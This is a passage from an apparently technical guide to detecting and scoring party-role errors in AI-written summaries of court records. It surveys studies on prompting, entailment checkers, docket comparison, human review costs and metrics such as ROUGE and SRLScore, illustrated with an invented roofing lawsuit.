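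Complicated grammar has a similar effect. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses. A legal equivalent would be "The supplier that the customer that the contractor sued brought into the case objected." Half the sentences described likely events and half unlikely ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified who had acted in 74.6% of questions about likely events and 59.5% of questions about unlikely ones.

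Reasoning before answering helped a great deal. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the simplest questions, which asked what someone did or who did something to them.

| Nested clauses | Likely events | Likely, with reasoning | Unlikely events | Unlikely, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 100.0% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 97.9% | 66.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 94.6% | 43.0% | 91.9% |

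Six nested clauses would be extreme even for a contract, so it is more useful to compare the second and last columns, where reasoning removed most of the drop in accuracy caused by unlikely events. But reasoning sometimes made results worse. On questions that involved counting the participants or following a chain of actions, it lowered Claude's accuracy on the simplest unlikely sentences from 95.0% to 82.5%. In another test, Gemini concluded in its reasoning that nobody had read the mailman his rights, although a teacher had done so in the sentence.

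None of these experiments tested legal expectations, such as that states prosecute and companies get sued. A customer can sue a roofer, whereas a cocktail can't blend a bartender. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) makes a similar distinction, with separate sentence sets for impossible events and merely untypical ones. Most legal reversals are untypical rather than impossible, so the record may be the only thing that rules them out. Expecting the State to prosecute would help a model with the Reyes case, but expecting companies to be sued would hurt in Alder's lawsuit, where the company is the plaintiff.

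### Knowledge from training

A model may also have learned something about the people in a case. Madhusudan and colleagues cite a 2024 test, Fakepedia, in which GPT-4 ignored false passages and gave the memorized answer 99% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, and those passages contradicted facts it had memorized. A model is unlikely to have memorized anything about a local roofing dispute.

The clearest legal example so far is Legal-LED, a model trained on US securities cases, which put the Securities and Exchange Commission into a summary of an Indian judgment. Well-known defendants are probably at greater risk of such errors than obscure ones, particularly when a new ruling overturns an outcome that was widely reported before the model's training ended.

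Someone who finds a reversal can test for its cause by editing the record and summarizing it again several times:

- **Exchange the two parties' names throughout.** If the model represents roles weakly, it should make mistakes about equally often in both versions. If expectations are to blame, mistakes should be concentrated in the version with the less typical plaintiff.
- **Replace real names with invented ones.** If the mistakes disappear, knowledge from training is the likely cause.
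- **Remove the other parties and proceedings.** If this helps, the model was probably losing track among too many names.

None of the studies above tested this proposal on court records. The causes can also combine, since a model that loses track of a role may rely more on what is typical.

### Writing from an event table

The methods below don't require retraining the model that writes the summary. No one has measured their effect on participant errors in legal summaries, so the argument for using them relies on related results and on how the methods work.

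The most promising approach is to extract the events into a table first, then write the summary only from that table. This separates working out who did what from choosing and phrasing the content, and it lets a person check the table before any prose is written. Emura and Sugawara's results indirectly support this approach, because adding a second task made some models worse at reading roles.

*LexChronos* (Tummepalli and Anish, 2026) tested a version of this with timelines of Indian Supreme Court cases. One small model extracts the events, and another scores the list and sends it back for revision until the score stops improving. When GPT-4 compared summaries, it preferred those written from timelines in as many as 75% of cases. But GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had invented the judgments, which averaged about 550 and 1,000 words, far shorter than most real ones. The timeline also has fields for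 the date, event, judge and precedents, but none for the agent or patient. GPT-4's preference is therefore weak evidence that the summaries identified the parties correctly.

Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2026), in *A Tree-of-Thoughts Inspired Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Judgement Summarization using LLMs*, extracted sentences instead of events. Their first prompt asks for the key sentences on the facts, issues, ruling and reasoning. The second asks the model to score that selection for completeness and exact copying, and the third asks for a summary based only on the selection. On 50 real Indian judgments, they measured how many two-word sequences each summary shared with an expert's. Compared with asking for a summary directly, this method raised the score from 0.249 to 0.306 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.230 to 0.239 for Llama 3.2. The researchers did not measure faithfulness. Software could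 check for exact copying more reliably than a model grading its own work.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a model selects source passages, plans the sentences and then writes them one at a time. In general-purpose tests, the method produced shorter citations, and the quality of the text held steady or improved. Shorter citations would make each statement about a party quicker to check.

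Results from an older system, SlotSum, suggest that correcting the table matters more than having one. *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition* (2024) describes how SlotSum writes a template with blanks and fills them with facts from the documents. It reduced hallucinations when it could correct those facts against a trusted outside source, but without the corrections it performed about as well as other systems. For a court record, the party table that a person has already checked can serve as the trusted source.

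### Planning names and requiring quotations

A simpler plan is a list of the names, dates and numbers the summary will use. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a model to write such a list before summarizing a news article. Planning alone did not ensure faithfulness, because the list could also contain invented names. The researchers therefore deleted everything in the list that did not appear in the article and had the model write from what was left.

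They tested this separately on articles that contained every name in the reference summary and on articles that lacked at least one. The share of names in the generated summaries that came from the article rose from 75.1% to 94.3% in the first group and from 35.7% to 74.6% in the second. Human ratings of faithfulness, on a five-point scale, barely changed in the first group (4.13 to 4.09) and rose from 3.31 to 3.53 in the second.

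The same check should catch many names inserted from outside the record, such as Simon Vale, but not a reversal, which uses only names from the record. A plan for a legal summary therefore has to record roles as well as names.

Requiring a quotation for every statement about a party makes the statement easier to check. In *Gavel* (2026), the prompt for extracting facts from legal cases requires supporting text copied exactly, and an empty answer if the documents contain nothing relevant. However, *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models often return quotations that differ from the source by a few words or word fragments. Even a missing "by" can reverse who sued whom. The paper's remedy is to restrict the model, while it is quoting, to text that continues a passage in the source. Users of ordinary chatbots usually can't do that, but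 they can search the record for each quotation.

A model can quote a record accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo could have quoted the lawyers' names correctly from the contempt judgment and still called them the guilty appellants.

The prompt should also ask for names instead of party labels, which makes the summary easier to check. Jang and colleagues measured gains from rewriting the source text, so their results do not show how much this instruction helps when a model writes the summary.

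### A two-step prompt for the Alder record

The following prompts combine these ideas but remain untested. The first goes to the model with the record and the checked party table:

> List every claim, charge, ruling, appeal and piece of testimony in these documents. Give each its own numbered row with these columns: event; who acted; whom they acted on; whether it is an allegation, an argument, testimony or a ruling, and whose; the exact sentence that supports the row; document and page. Use full names from the party table in place of labels and pronouns. If the documents do not identify someone, write "unclear". Do not add anything you know from elsewhere.

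Part of a correct answer, with invented quotations, would look like this:

| Row | Event | Who acted | On whom | Standing | Exact words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suit for $48,000 in unpaid invoices | Alder Roofing | Mara Finch | Alder's allegation | "Alder Roofing seeks $48,000 from Mara Finch for unpaid invoices." | Complaint, p. 2 |
| 2 | Dismissal of that claim | The court | Alder Roofing | Ruling | "The court dismisses the plaintiff's claim." | Trial judgment, p. 8 |
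| 3 | Award of $30,000 to Mara Finch | The court | Alder Roofing | Ruling | "The court awards the defendant $30,000 on the counterclaim." | Trial judgment, p. 9 |
| 4 | Appeal against the award | Alder Roofing | Mara Finch | Alder's argument | "The appellant argues that the award is too high." | Appeal decision, p. 4 |
| 5 | Acquittal of forging invoices | The court | Paul Reyes | Ruling | "The court finds Paul Reyes not guilty of forging invoices." | Criminal judgment, p. 6 |

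Before the second step, software should search the record for every quotation. It should also flag rows 2, 3 and 4 for a person to check against the party table, because their quotations identify the parties only by labels. If the model had named Finch in row 4 as the one who appealed, the quotation would still match the record.

The second prompt goes to the model with the corrected table and without the record:

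> Write a summary of no more than 150 words using only this table. Put the actor's name before the verb. Attribute every allegation and argument to the person or organization that made it. Give the outcome of each claim, charge and appeal, or state that the table does not contain it. List any "unclear" rows at the end. After each sentence, give its row numbers.

From these five rows, the model should produce something like this:

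> Alder Roofing sued Mara Finch, alleging that she owed $48,000 in unpaid invoices, but the court dismissed the claim (rows 1, 2). The court ordered Alder to pay Finch $30,000 on her counterclaim (row 3). Alder appealed, arguing that the award was too high; the table does not contain the outcome (row 4). In a criminal case, the court acquitted Paul Reyes of forging invoices (row 5).

Withholding the record in the second step keeps the model from picking up a stray name from it, but the summary will repeat any mistake left in the table and omit any event missing from it. For a long file, it is safer to run the first prompt separately on each proceeding and have a person look for gaps before combining the tables.

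### Summaries for one side

The prompt can also change which true facts a summary contains. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions. For the criminal cases, they asked the models to write as a judge, a prosecutor or a defense attorney, or assigned no role.

Summaries for defense attorneys contained fewer of the facts than those for judges. In a small sample, three reviewers with Swiss legal training rated all of o1's defense summaries as favorable to the defense, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The prompts differed in more than the role, since the defense prompt called for arguments that supported the client, while the prosecutor prompt called for facts on both sides.

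The automatic scores were less clear. Cho and colleagues subtracted the share of unfavorable facts a summary included from the share of favorable ones. Defense summaries favored the defense by 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points, depending on which model graded them. Summaries with no assigned role favored it slightly more, by 4.7 or 4.8 points, so leaving out the role does not guarantee balance.

Cho and colleagues measured slant, which is different from participant error. A summary for Alder's lawyer that leaves out the finding of negligent work is slanted, but it may still give everyone the right role. "The court held that Finch owed Alder $48,000" is a participant error whoever the summary is for. Slant can still mislead a reader about someone's legal standing. "The State charged Paul Reyes with forging invoices" is true, but without the acquittal it suggests he is still awaiting a verdict.

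## Checking a finished summary against the record

A model can write the wrong name even when it works from a checked event table, and many users have only a finished summary and the record. Checking one against the other takes six steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Replace pronouns and labels with names.
3. Find the passages in the record that bear on each claim.
4. Test whether those passages entail the claim.
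5. Compare every statement about a party with the docket's party list.
6. Send doubtful claims to a person.

The studies below test single steps, mostly on other kinds of error, and none tests the whole sequence. This invented summary of the Alder record will serve as an example:

> Alder Roofing sued Mara Finch over unpaid invoices, but she won $30,000 and appealed. The State charged the company's office manager with forging invoices.

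It contains two participant errors. Alder appealed, not Finch, and the State charged Paul Reyes, the estimator, not Leo Grant, the office manager.

### Splitting the summary into claims

The first sentence makes three claims, and two of them are right, so a checker that judges the sentence as a whole may accept it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a model that did this, treating a multipart statement as one unit and accepting it on partial evidence.

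*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives an idea of how much splitting claims into parts can help. Hobbs and Hinson sell the checker they describe, which combines three models and tests each part of a claim. On a set of news summaries, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported ones, while one of its component models, checking each summary as a whole, caught 21. Only the full system caught some of the errors, including swapped sides and a writer the article never named.

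Splitting a sentence too finely, however, can turn an acquittal or an allegation into a statement of fact. "The court acquitted Paul Reyes of forging invoices" can become "Paul Reyes forged invoices", and "Alder alleged that Finch owed $48,000" can become "Finch owed $48,000". *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating single facts and keeping the context that gives them meaning, and addresses it by scoring the evidence again against the full claim. For court records, a safe rule is to keep the verb, both participants and the speaker together in one claim.

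Splitting a text into claims before checking it may bring only a small gain for the time it takes. Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, compared checkers on legal answers, some of which GPT-4o had subtly altered. A method that extracted claims and then verified them scored 0.77 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for good and bad answers, and took 26.1 seconds per answer. A single direct question to GPT-4o scored 0.76 and took 2.2 seconds. However, only one of the errors the team classified in their development set was a misattribution, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well either method catches participant errors.

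### Replacing pronouns and labels with names

After splitting, the third claim reads "She appealed", which nobody can check without knowing who "she" is. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes software that detects this problem. In its example, splitting a sentence about Albert Einstein leaves the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". The software flags the missing name and puts it back.

A checker may need more than a name to judge a claim correctly. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John Smith's view of government regulation that leaves out what is being regulated. A checker may call the claim false because of his view on regulating something else. In the Alder record, a checker may instead wrongly accept a claim. If the summary says "Mara Finch sued Alder Roofing" without the sum or the reason, the checker may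 match it to her counterclaim.

A model that has already read the record may, like a human annotator, replace a pronoun with the correct name from the record and so hide the summary's error. Here, it could turn "She appealed" into "Alder Roofing appealed". The model should therefore replace pronouns using only the summary. If the summary never gives a name for a description, such as "the company's office manager", the name has to come from the party table. The doubtful claims then read "Mara Finch appealed" and "The State charged Leo Grant with forging invoices".

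### Finding the evidence

If the record is short enough, the checker can read all of it. Otherwise it has to search, and Wu and Zhang found that search models often return passages with the roles reversed. A search for "Mara Finch appealed" also favors passages that mention Finch. Searching for the event without the parties, such as "notice of appeal", should find the right document no matter who filed it, although nobody seems to have tested this on court records.

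The model that judges entailment may not be the best one for finding evidence. In *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025), three analysts judged the passages that two methods had picked as support for 30 summary sentences. They preferred passages picked by similarity of meaning to those picked by an entailment model. Three separate supporting sentences also worked better than one sentence with its neighbors. This was a small experiment from 2023 on news, but the second result makes sense for court files, where one sentence may refer to "the appellant" and another give the appellant's name.

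Some checkers use scattered evidence poorly even after a search finds it. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), which included legal documents in its tests, reports that extra context generally helped but made little difference to checkers built on entailment models. These checkers compare short stretches of text, so giving them the caption as well as the ruling may not help.

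When a search finds nothing, the record may lack the information or the search may have missed it. A verdict of "not found" is therefore stronger when the checker has read the whole record.

### Testing entailment with PARCEL

Next, a model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) introduced PARCEL, the most relevant test of this step because it covers court decisions and scores several kinds of wrong claim separately.

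The claims in Demir and Canbaz's dataset imitate explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers add after a citation to explain what the case decided. Demir and Canbaz took 85 decisions that the New York Court of Appeals issued in 2024 and 2025. A language model, guided by 180 examples from real briefs, wrote up to ten supported claims about each decision, 849 in all. It then altered them to produce claims that the decision contradicted and claims that it did not address. Of the 3,396 claims in the full set, about half are contradicted, a quarter are supported and a quarter are not addressed.

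The model made the contradicted claims in four ways. The table lists each one with the average accuracy of the seven models that Demir and Canbaz tested and the closest of the five working kinds of participant error.

| Alteration | Average accuracy | Closest working kind |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a named entity with another from the same decision | 0.91 | Party substitution, if the entity is a party |
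| Move a holding between the majority and the dissent | 0.86 | Speaker error |
| Reverse the outcome, for example from "affirmed" to "reversed" | 0.96 | Status error |
| Change a condition, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 0.97 | None |

Each model received the full decision and one claim, with no worked examples. The false entailment rate is the share of bad claims that a model wrongly labels as supported:

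False entailment rate = P(model answers "supported" | the claim is contradicted or not found)

| Model | Overall accuracy | False entailment, all bad claims | Contradicted claims only | Claims not found only | Accuracy on swapped entities | Accuracy on majority and dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.95 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
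| GLM-4.7 | 0.94 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.93 | 6.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.90 | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 19.2% | 4.4% | 48.8% | 0.81 | 0.93 |

All seven models were worse at detecting missing support than contradictions. On average, they accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address and 4.3% of those it contradicted. Llama 3.3 accounts for much of that gap, but without it the averages are still 9.9% and 4.3%. An entailment check may therefore be more likely to miss an invented defendant than a swapped one, since no sentence in the record contradicts the claim that the State charged Simon Vale.

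One reason models miss unsupported claims in a summary is that they fill gaps in the record with what they already know. Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. One described an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the statute's number, and models that knew what the statute covers accepted the claim. Some lawyers would call that a fair paraphrase, but accepting a claim about a person's role that the record doesn't state is harder to excuse.

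Prior knowledge can also make a checker reject a correct claim. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested models that graded answers against a supplied reference. Replacing the name in the reference with a random one lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 98.3% to 71.1% on one set of questions and from 97.8% to 56.7% on another. In one example, the altered reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The grader marked a matching answer wrong because it relied on prior knowledge that the enemy was Shere Khan. A checker could likewise reject an accurate summary of a ruling that overturned a famous conviction.

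PARCEL's claims are synthetic, and its "entity" category includes statutes and judges as well as co-defendants, so its scores are not accuracy rates for parties. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, because it extracted the real examples that guided the writing of the claims. On the other hand, none of the seven models is among today's leading ones, and the 0.91 score for swapped entities slightly understates how useful they are as a filter, because a model that labels a swapped claim "not found" loses the point even though a person would still see the flag.

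### What these rates mean for 20,000 claims

Suppose that a law firm checks 20,000 claims about parties and that 2% of them, or 400, are wrong. The 2% is an assumption, close to the rough estimate of 1.6% from *CanLegalRAGBench*. Suppose also that the checker catches 91% of wrong claims, PARCEL's average for swapped entities, and wrongly flags 2.2% of correct ones, its average for supported claims. Then:

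- Caught: 400 × 0.91 = 364
- Missed: 400 − 364 = 36
- False alarms: 19,600 × 0.022 ≈ 431

The checker is right about nearly 98% of the correct claims, but more than half of its 795 flags are false alarms because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones. The check is still worthwhile. If a person resolves every flag correctly, the only errors left are among the claims the checker accepted, and about 0.19% of those are wrong, down from 2% before the check.

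Gemini 3 Flash caught 98% of swapped entities. It accepted 100% of supported claims, after rounding, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of them. At those rates, in a set of 400 wrong claims and 19,600 supported ones, it would catch 392 of the wrong claims, miss 8 and raise no more than 98 false alarms. At least four in five of its flags would be real errors.

That result depends on the kind of error and on how common errors are. If all 400 errors were holdings moved between majority and dissent, Gemini 3 Flash would miss 56 at its accuracy of 0.86, and GLM-4.7 would miss 8. At an error rate of 0.2%, the average checker would catch 36 of 40 wrong claims and raise 439 false alarms, so about one flag in 13 would point to a real error.

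### Models as checkers in two other legal tests

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether models could find errors in legal citations. They planted errors in excerpts from appellate briefs and added model-written statements of what cases had held, for a total of 1,300 entries. The errors included invented cases, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The models had to find the evidence themselves, and some ran as agents that could search legal databases and the web.

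| System | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Search helped GPT-5 find more errors, but most of its flags were still wrong. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error, and if errors were rarer, an even smaller share of its flags would be correct. The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misstated holdings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers.

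In the categories that Liu and colleagues examined, 36.7% of the agent's misses happened because it reached its 30-step limit before checking the citation. Others happened because it stopped early or answered in the wrong format. Ordinary software should therefore keep the list of claims and confirm that each one has a verdict.

In *TriBench-Ko*, 13 models judged prepared statements about Korean court decisions and related documents. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.933 on statements with invented or false content, but only 0.533 on statements that left out something legally important. An entailment check cannot catch such omissions, because every claim in an incomplete summary may be true. For example, a summary that omits Paul Reyes's acquittal could still pass. Finding omissions requires checking each event in the record against the summary.

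Some of the weaker models accepted almost every statement. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 97% of them, and A.X 3.1 Light to all of them. A.X's acceptance of a summary that reversed a Supreme Court ruling, described earlier, is therefore little evidence of a particular weakness with that kind of error. A team can easily detect such a checker by planting a few role reversals in summaries of its own cases.

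A neutral question like "Who appealed?" is also safer than a leading one like "Finch appealed, didn't she?" The researchers asked some questions both neutrally and with a leading remark, such as a suggestion that the lower court's decision was more persuasive. GPT-5.4 answered correctly under both wordings 83.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini 75.0%.

### Small trained checkers

One alternative to a general-purpose model is MiniCheck, a small model released in 2024 and trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared it with GPT-4o on about 3,000 claims from biographies. MiniCheck judged 83.1% of them correctly and GPT-4o 84.3%, but MiniCheck was much faster and cheaper. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck outscored GPT-4o on six of eleven datasets and tied on two.

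Newer checkers return more than a verdict. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *InFi-Check* (2026) trains its model on examples that include the supporting sentences, the type of error and a justification. For participant errors, the supporting sentence is the most useful of these, because it lets a person see at once who performed the action.

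By late 2026, larger "decision models", which answer fixed questions with probabilities, had overtaken MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 human-labelled claims. Hobbs and Hinson report a balanced accuracy of 79.51% for GauntletScore and 79.45% for Nimble-v4-max, the best of these models. The difference is well within the margin of error.

These scores are much lower than PARCEL's. Averaged over the benchmark's datasets, GauntletScore caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18.1% of supported ones. In the 20,000-claim example, it would miss 91 wrong claims and wrongly flag about 3,550 correct ones. LLM-AggreFact covers news, meetings and answers to general questions, and its claims can be vague or debatable, whereas PARCEL's errors were planted. Nobody has measured which set of rates is closer to how the checker would perform on real summaries of court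 files.

Training a checker on a specialist subject can help. *FISCAL* (2025) describes a version of MiniCheck retrained on claims about finance. The share of true claims it recognized rose from 58.2% to 85.0% on test data made the same way as the training data, but only from 45.6% to 58.4% and from 38.6% to 47.4% on two outside sets. A checker for party roles could be trained on correct claims and copies with the parties swapped, but these results suggest it should be tested on errors that models made on their own.

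### Whether several checkers fail independently

If two checkers each miss 9% of wrong claims and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same wrong claim only 0.81% of the time. In the worked example, a system that flagged every claim rejected by either checker would miss about 3 errors instead of 36, but raise about 850 false alarms instead of 431. A second checker that makes the same mistakes as the first catches no additional errors.

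Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on its size, *k*, and the average correlation between its members' errors, φ:

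effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model was 71.8% accurate. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so accuracy on clear statements about parties should be higher.

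The overlap in PARCEL was smaller but still substantial. All seven models were wrong on the same eight claims. If the models made mistakes independently at their overall error rates, that should happen about once in 80 million claims. Demir and Canbaz's own figures do not support their suggested remedy, majority voting, for this group of models. Four or more models were wrong on 158 claims, so a majority was right about 95% of the time, less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

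Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *TriBench-Ko* asked GPT-5.4 the same questions five times, and pairs of answers agreed 99.5% of the time. A better second check would use different evidence, such as the docket. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence can overlook the value of such a check, because it may matter in only a few cases.

### Comparing parties with the docket

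Court staff maintain the docket's party list, so its errors should be largely independent of a language model's. Software can look up each name on the list and compare its label with the verb in the claim. In the unpaid invoices example, the party that "sued" in the summary must be listed as the plaintiff. A party that "appealed" must be listed as the appellant, so the check would catch the error in "Mara Finch appealed". The table applies the check to the examples of the five working kinds of error.

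| Wrong sentence | What the party list contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Mara Finch sued Alder Roofing for $48,000 in unpaid invoices." | Alder is the plaintiff | Caught |
| "The State charged Leo Grant with forging invoices." | Reyes is the only defendant | Caught |
| "The State charged Alder's owner, Simon Vale, with forging invoices." | No Simon Vale | Caught |
| "The court convicted Paul Reyes of forging invoices." | Reyes is the defendant | Missed: the list has no verdicts |
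| "The court held that Finch owed Alder $48,000." | Both are parties | Missed: the list has no rulings |

The docket check therefore catches the invented defendants that entailment models tend to miss, but status and speaker errors still need the entailment check. The docket check would also have caught the accusation against Mark Walters, who was not a party to the lawsuit that ChatGPT described.

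False alarms will come from people who appear in the record but not on the party list, such as Grant, who testified. Software should flag such a person only when the summary describes him as a party. Parties who joined or left during the case and companies that changed their names will also cause false alarms.

Failing to find a docket doesn't prove that a claim is false. Liu and colleagues found 132 genuine citations in their test set that returned no result in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. PACER, the official federal system, charges by the page, which may tempt a team to skip the lookup. If the checking system can't obtain the docket, it should mark the claim as unchecked.

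The comparison should use the docket, not the party table the model used to write the summary. If that table wrongly lists Finch as the appellant, the summary will repeat the error, and a check against the same table will not catch it.

### Human review and its cost

A person should review every claim that either check flags, and some that pass both. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue in *Position* (2026) that experts should confirm a model's verdicts on high-risk legal claims, because automated judges share the weaknesses of the systems they judge. They expect automated judges to accept on-topic sources that do not support the claim, and to reject reasonable inferences by reading too strictly. In a case summary, high-risk claims include any statement that a named person committed, was tried for or was convicted of a crime.

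Review time depends mostly on the number of false alarms. Assuming three minutes per claim, a reviewer would need 1,000 hours to read all 20,000 claims. The 795 flags from the average PARCEL model would take about 40 hours, and the 490 or fewer from Gemini 3 Flash would take at most 25. At GauntletScore's rates on general text, the flags would take about 190 hours. GauntletScore reduces false alarms by counting a contradiction only when two models agree, and acknowledges that it catches fewer errors as a result. For criminal accusations, it is safer to have a person check any claim that even one model flags.

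How the system presents the evidence affects the three minutes. B and colleagues quote a finding that people took up to three times as long to verify cited information when systems moved from quoting sources toward rewriting them. Each flagged claim should therefore appear beside the exact words the checker relied on.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking these summaries. A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before trial, and the nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines. A model extracts a list of facts, each with its page and line numbers. The lawyer can then compare two summaries side by side, with shared and missing facts in different colors, or correct a single summary with the transcript open next to it. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million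 life insurance policy. The cited lines contain the amount but not the words "life insurance", so the tool marks the citation as insufficient.

Farzi and colleagues did not test whether the prototype saves time or catches more errors, but they cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text reduced legal experts' editing time and increased their trust. The added trust is useful only if the highlights are right. If the model that lists the facts confuses the lawyer asking a question with the witness answering it, the tool may mark a correct summary as wrong.

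Courts are beginning to require human checks of filings prepared with generative AI, but not specifically for participant errors. In September 2026, according to Hobbs and Hinson, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a person verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any such filing. A filing could pass all three checks and still name the wrong appellant.

Reviewers should also sample the claims that passed, although a small sample will find few errors. In the worked example, the average checker accepts 19,205 claims, of which 36 are wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about one wrong claim and take 25 hours to read. If reviewers instead used those hours to read every accepted claim that someone committed a crime, they would miss other errors but would check the claims where an error is most likely to harm a named person.

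## Scoring a system: metrics that track who did what to whom

Someone choosing between two summarization systems, or checking whether an update made one worse, needs a score over many summaries. The most familiar scores barely change when a summary swaps the roles of two parties.

Metrics that do better often compare "arguments", which can mean either a verb's participants, such as the agent and the patient, or the lines of legal reasoning that lead to a decision. Researchers have built metrics for both.

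### Why word overlap misses a reversal

ROUGE scores compare a system's summary with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both summaries contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often report each as an F1 score.

Suppose a 100-word summary matches the reference exactly except for one swap of two one-word names. All 100 words still match, so ROUGE-1 stays at 1.0. Each name belonged to two word pairs, so 95 of the 99 pairs still match and ROUGE-2 falls only to about 0.96. ROUGE-L falls to 0.98.

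A correct paraphrase can score worse than a reversal. The table compares two summaries with the reference "Alder sued Finch".

| Summary | Correct | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Finch was sued by Alder" | Yes | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Finch sued Alder" | No | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |

BERTScore compares vectors that represent words in context, so it can recognize synonyms, but it has a similar weakness. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), GPT-4o inserted a factual mistake into every sentence of some reference summaries by replacing a few words. ROUGE-L and BERTScore barely fell, while a metric that used a graph of the story's characters fell sharply.

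### Matching events

A more direct method is to reduce each sentence to an agent, an event and a patient, then look for the same combination in the record. Here is an invented summary with one reversal:

> Mara Finch sued Alder Roofing for $48,000 in unpaid invoices and claimed against it for negligent work. She also brought a third-party claim against Dunmore Supply. The court ordered Alder to pay Finch $30,000. Alder appealed against Finch.

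| Event | Summary | Record | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit over unpaid invoices | Finch against Alder | Alder against Finch | No |
| Claim for negligent work | Finch against Alder | Finch against Alder | Yes |
| Third-party claim | Finch against Dunmore | Finch against Dunmore | Yes |
| Order to pay $30,000 | Court against Alder | Court against Alder | Yes |
| Appeal | Alder against Finch | Alder against Finch | Yes |

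Four of the five events match, for a score of 0.8. The score is easy to interpret, but it depends on extracting the events correctly. Software that treats the subject as the agent and the other party as the patient will make mistakes like these:

| Sentence | Correct | Extracted event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mara Finch was sued by Alder Roofing for $48,000." | Yes | Finch sued Alder | False mismatch |
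| "Alder Roofing was sued by Mara Finch for $48,000." | No | Alder sued Finch | False match |
| "Alder Roofing sued the respondent for $48,000." | Yes | Alder sued "the respondent" | False mismatch |

A fully correct five-event summary that uses one passive sentence and once calls a party "the respondent" could therefore score 0.6, below the summary with the real reversal. Reading passives correctly requires software that identifies semantic roles. To replace "the respondent" with a name, the software also needs the party table for the right proceeding.

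### SRLScore

Semantic role labeling identifies each verb's participants and their roles, whatever the word order. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (Fan et al., 2023) introduces SRLScore, a metric based on this task. Software turns each verb in the source and the summary into a list of seven items, some of which may be empty: agent, negation, relation (the verb), patient, recipient, time and location.

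For a summary event *s* and a source event *r*, the support score is:

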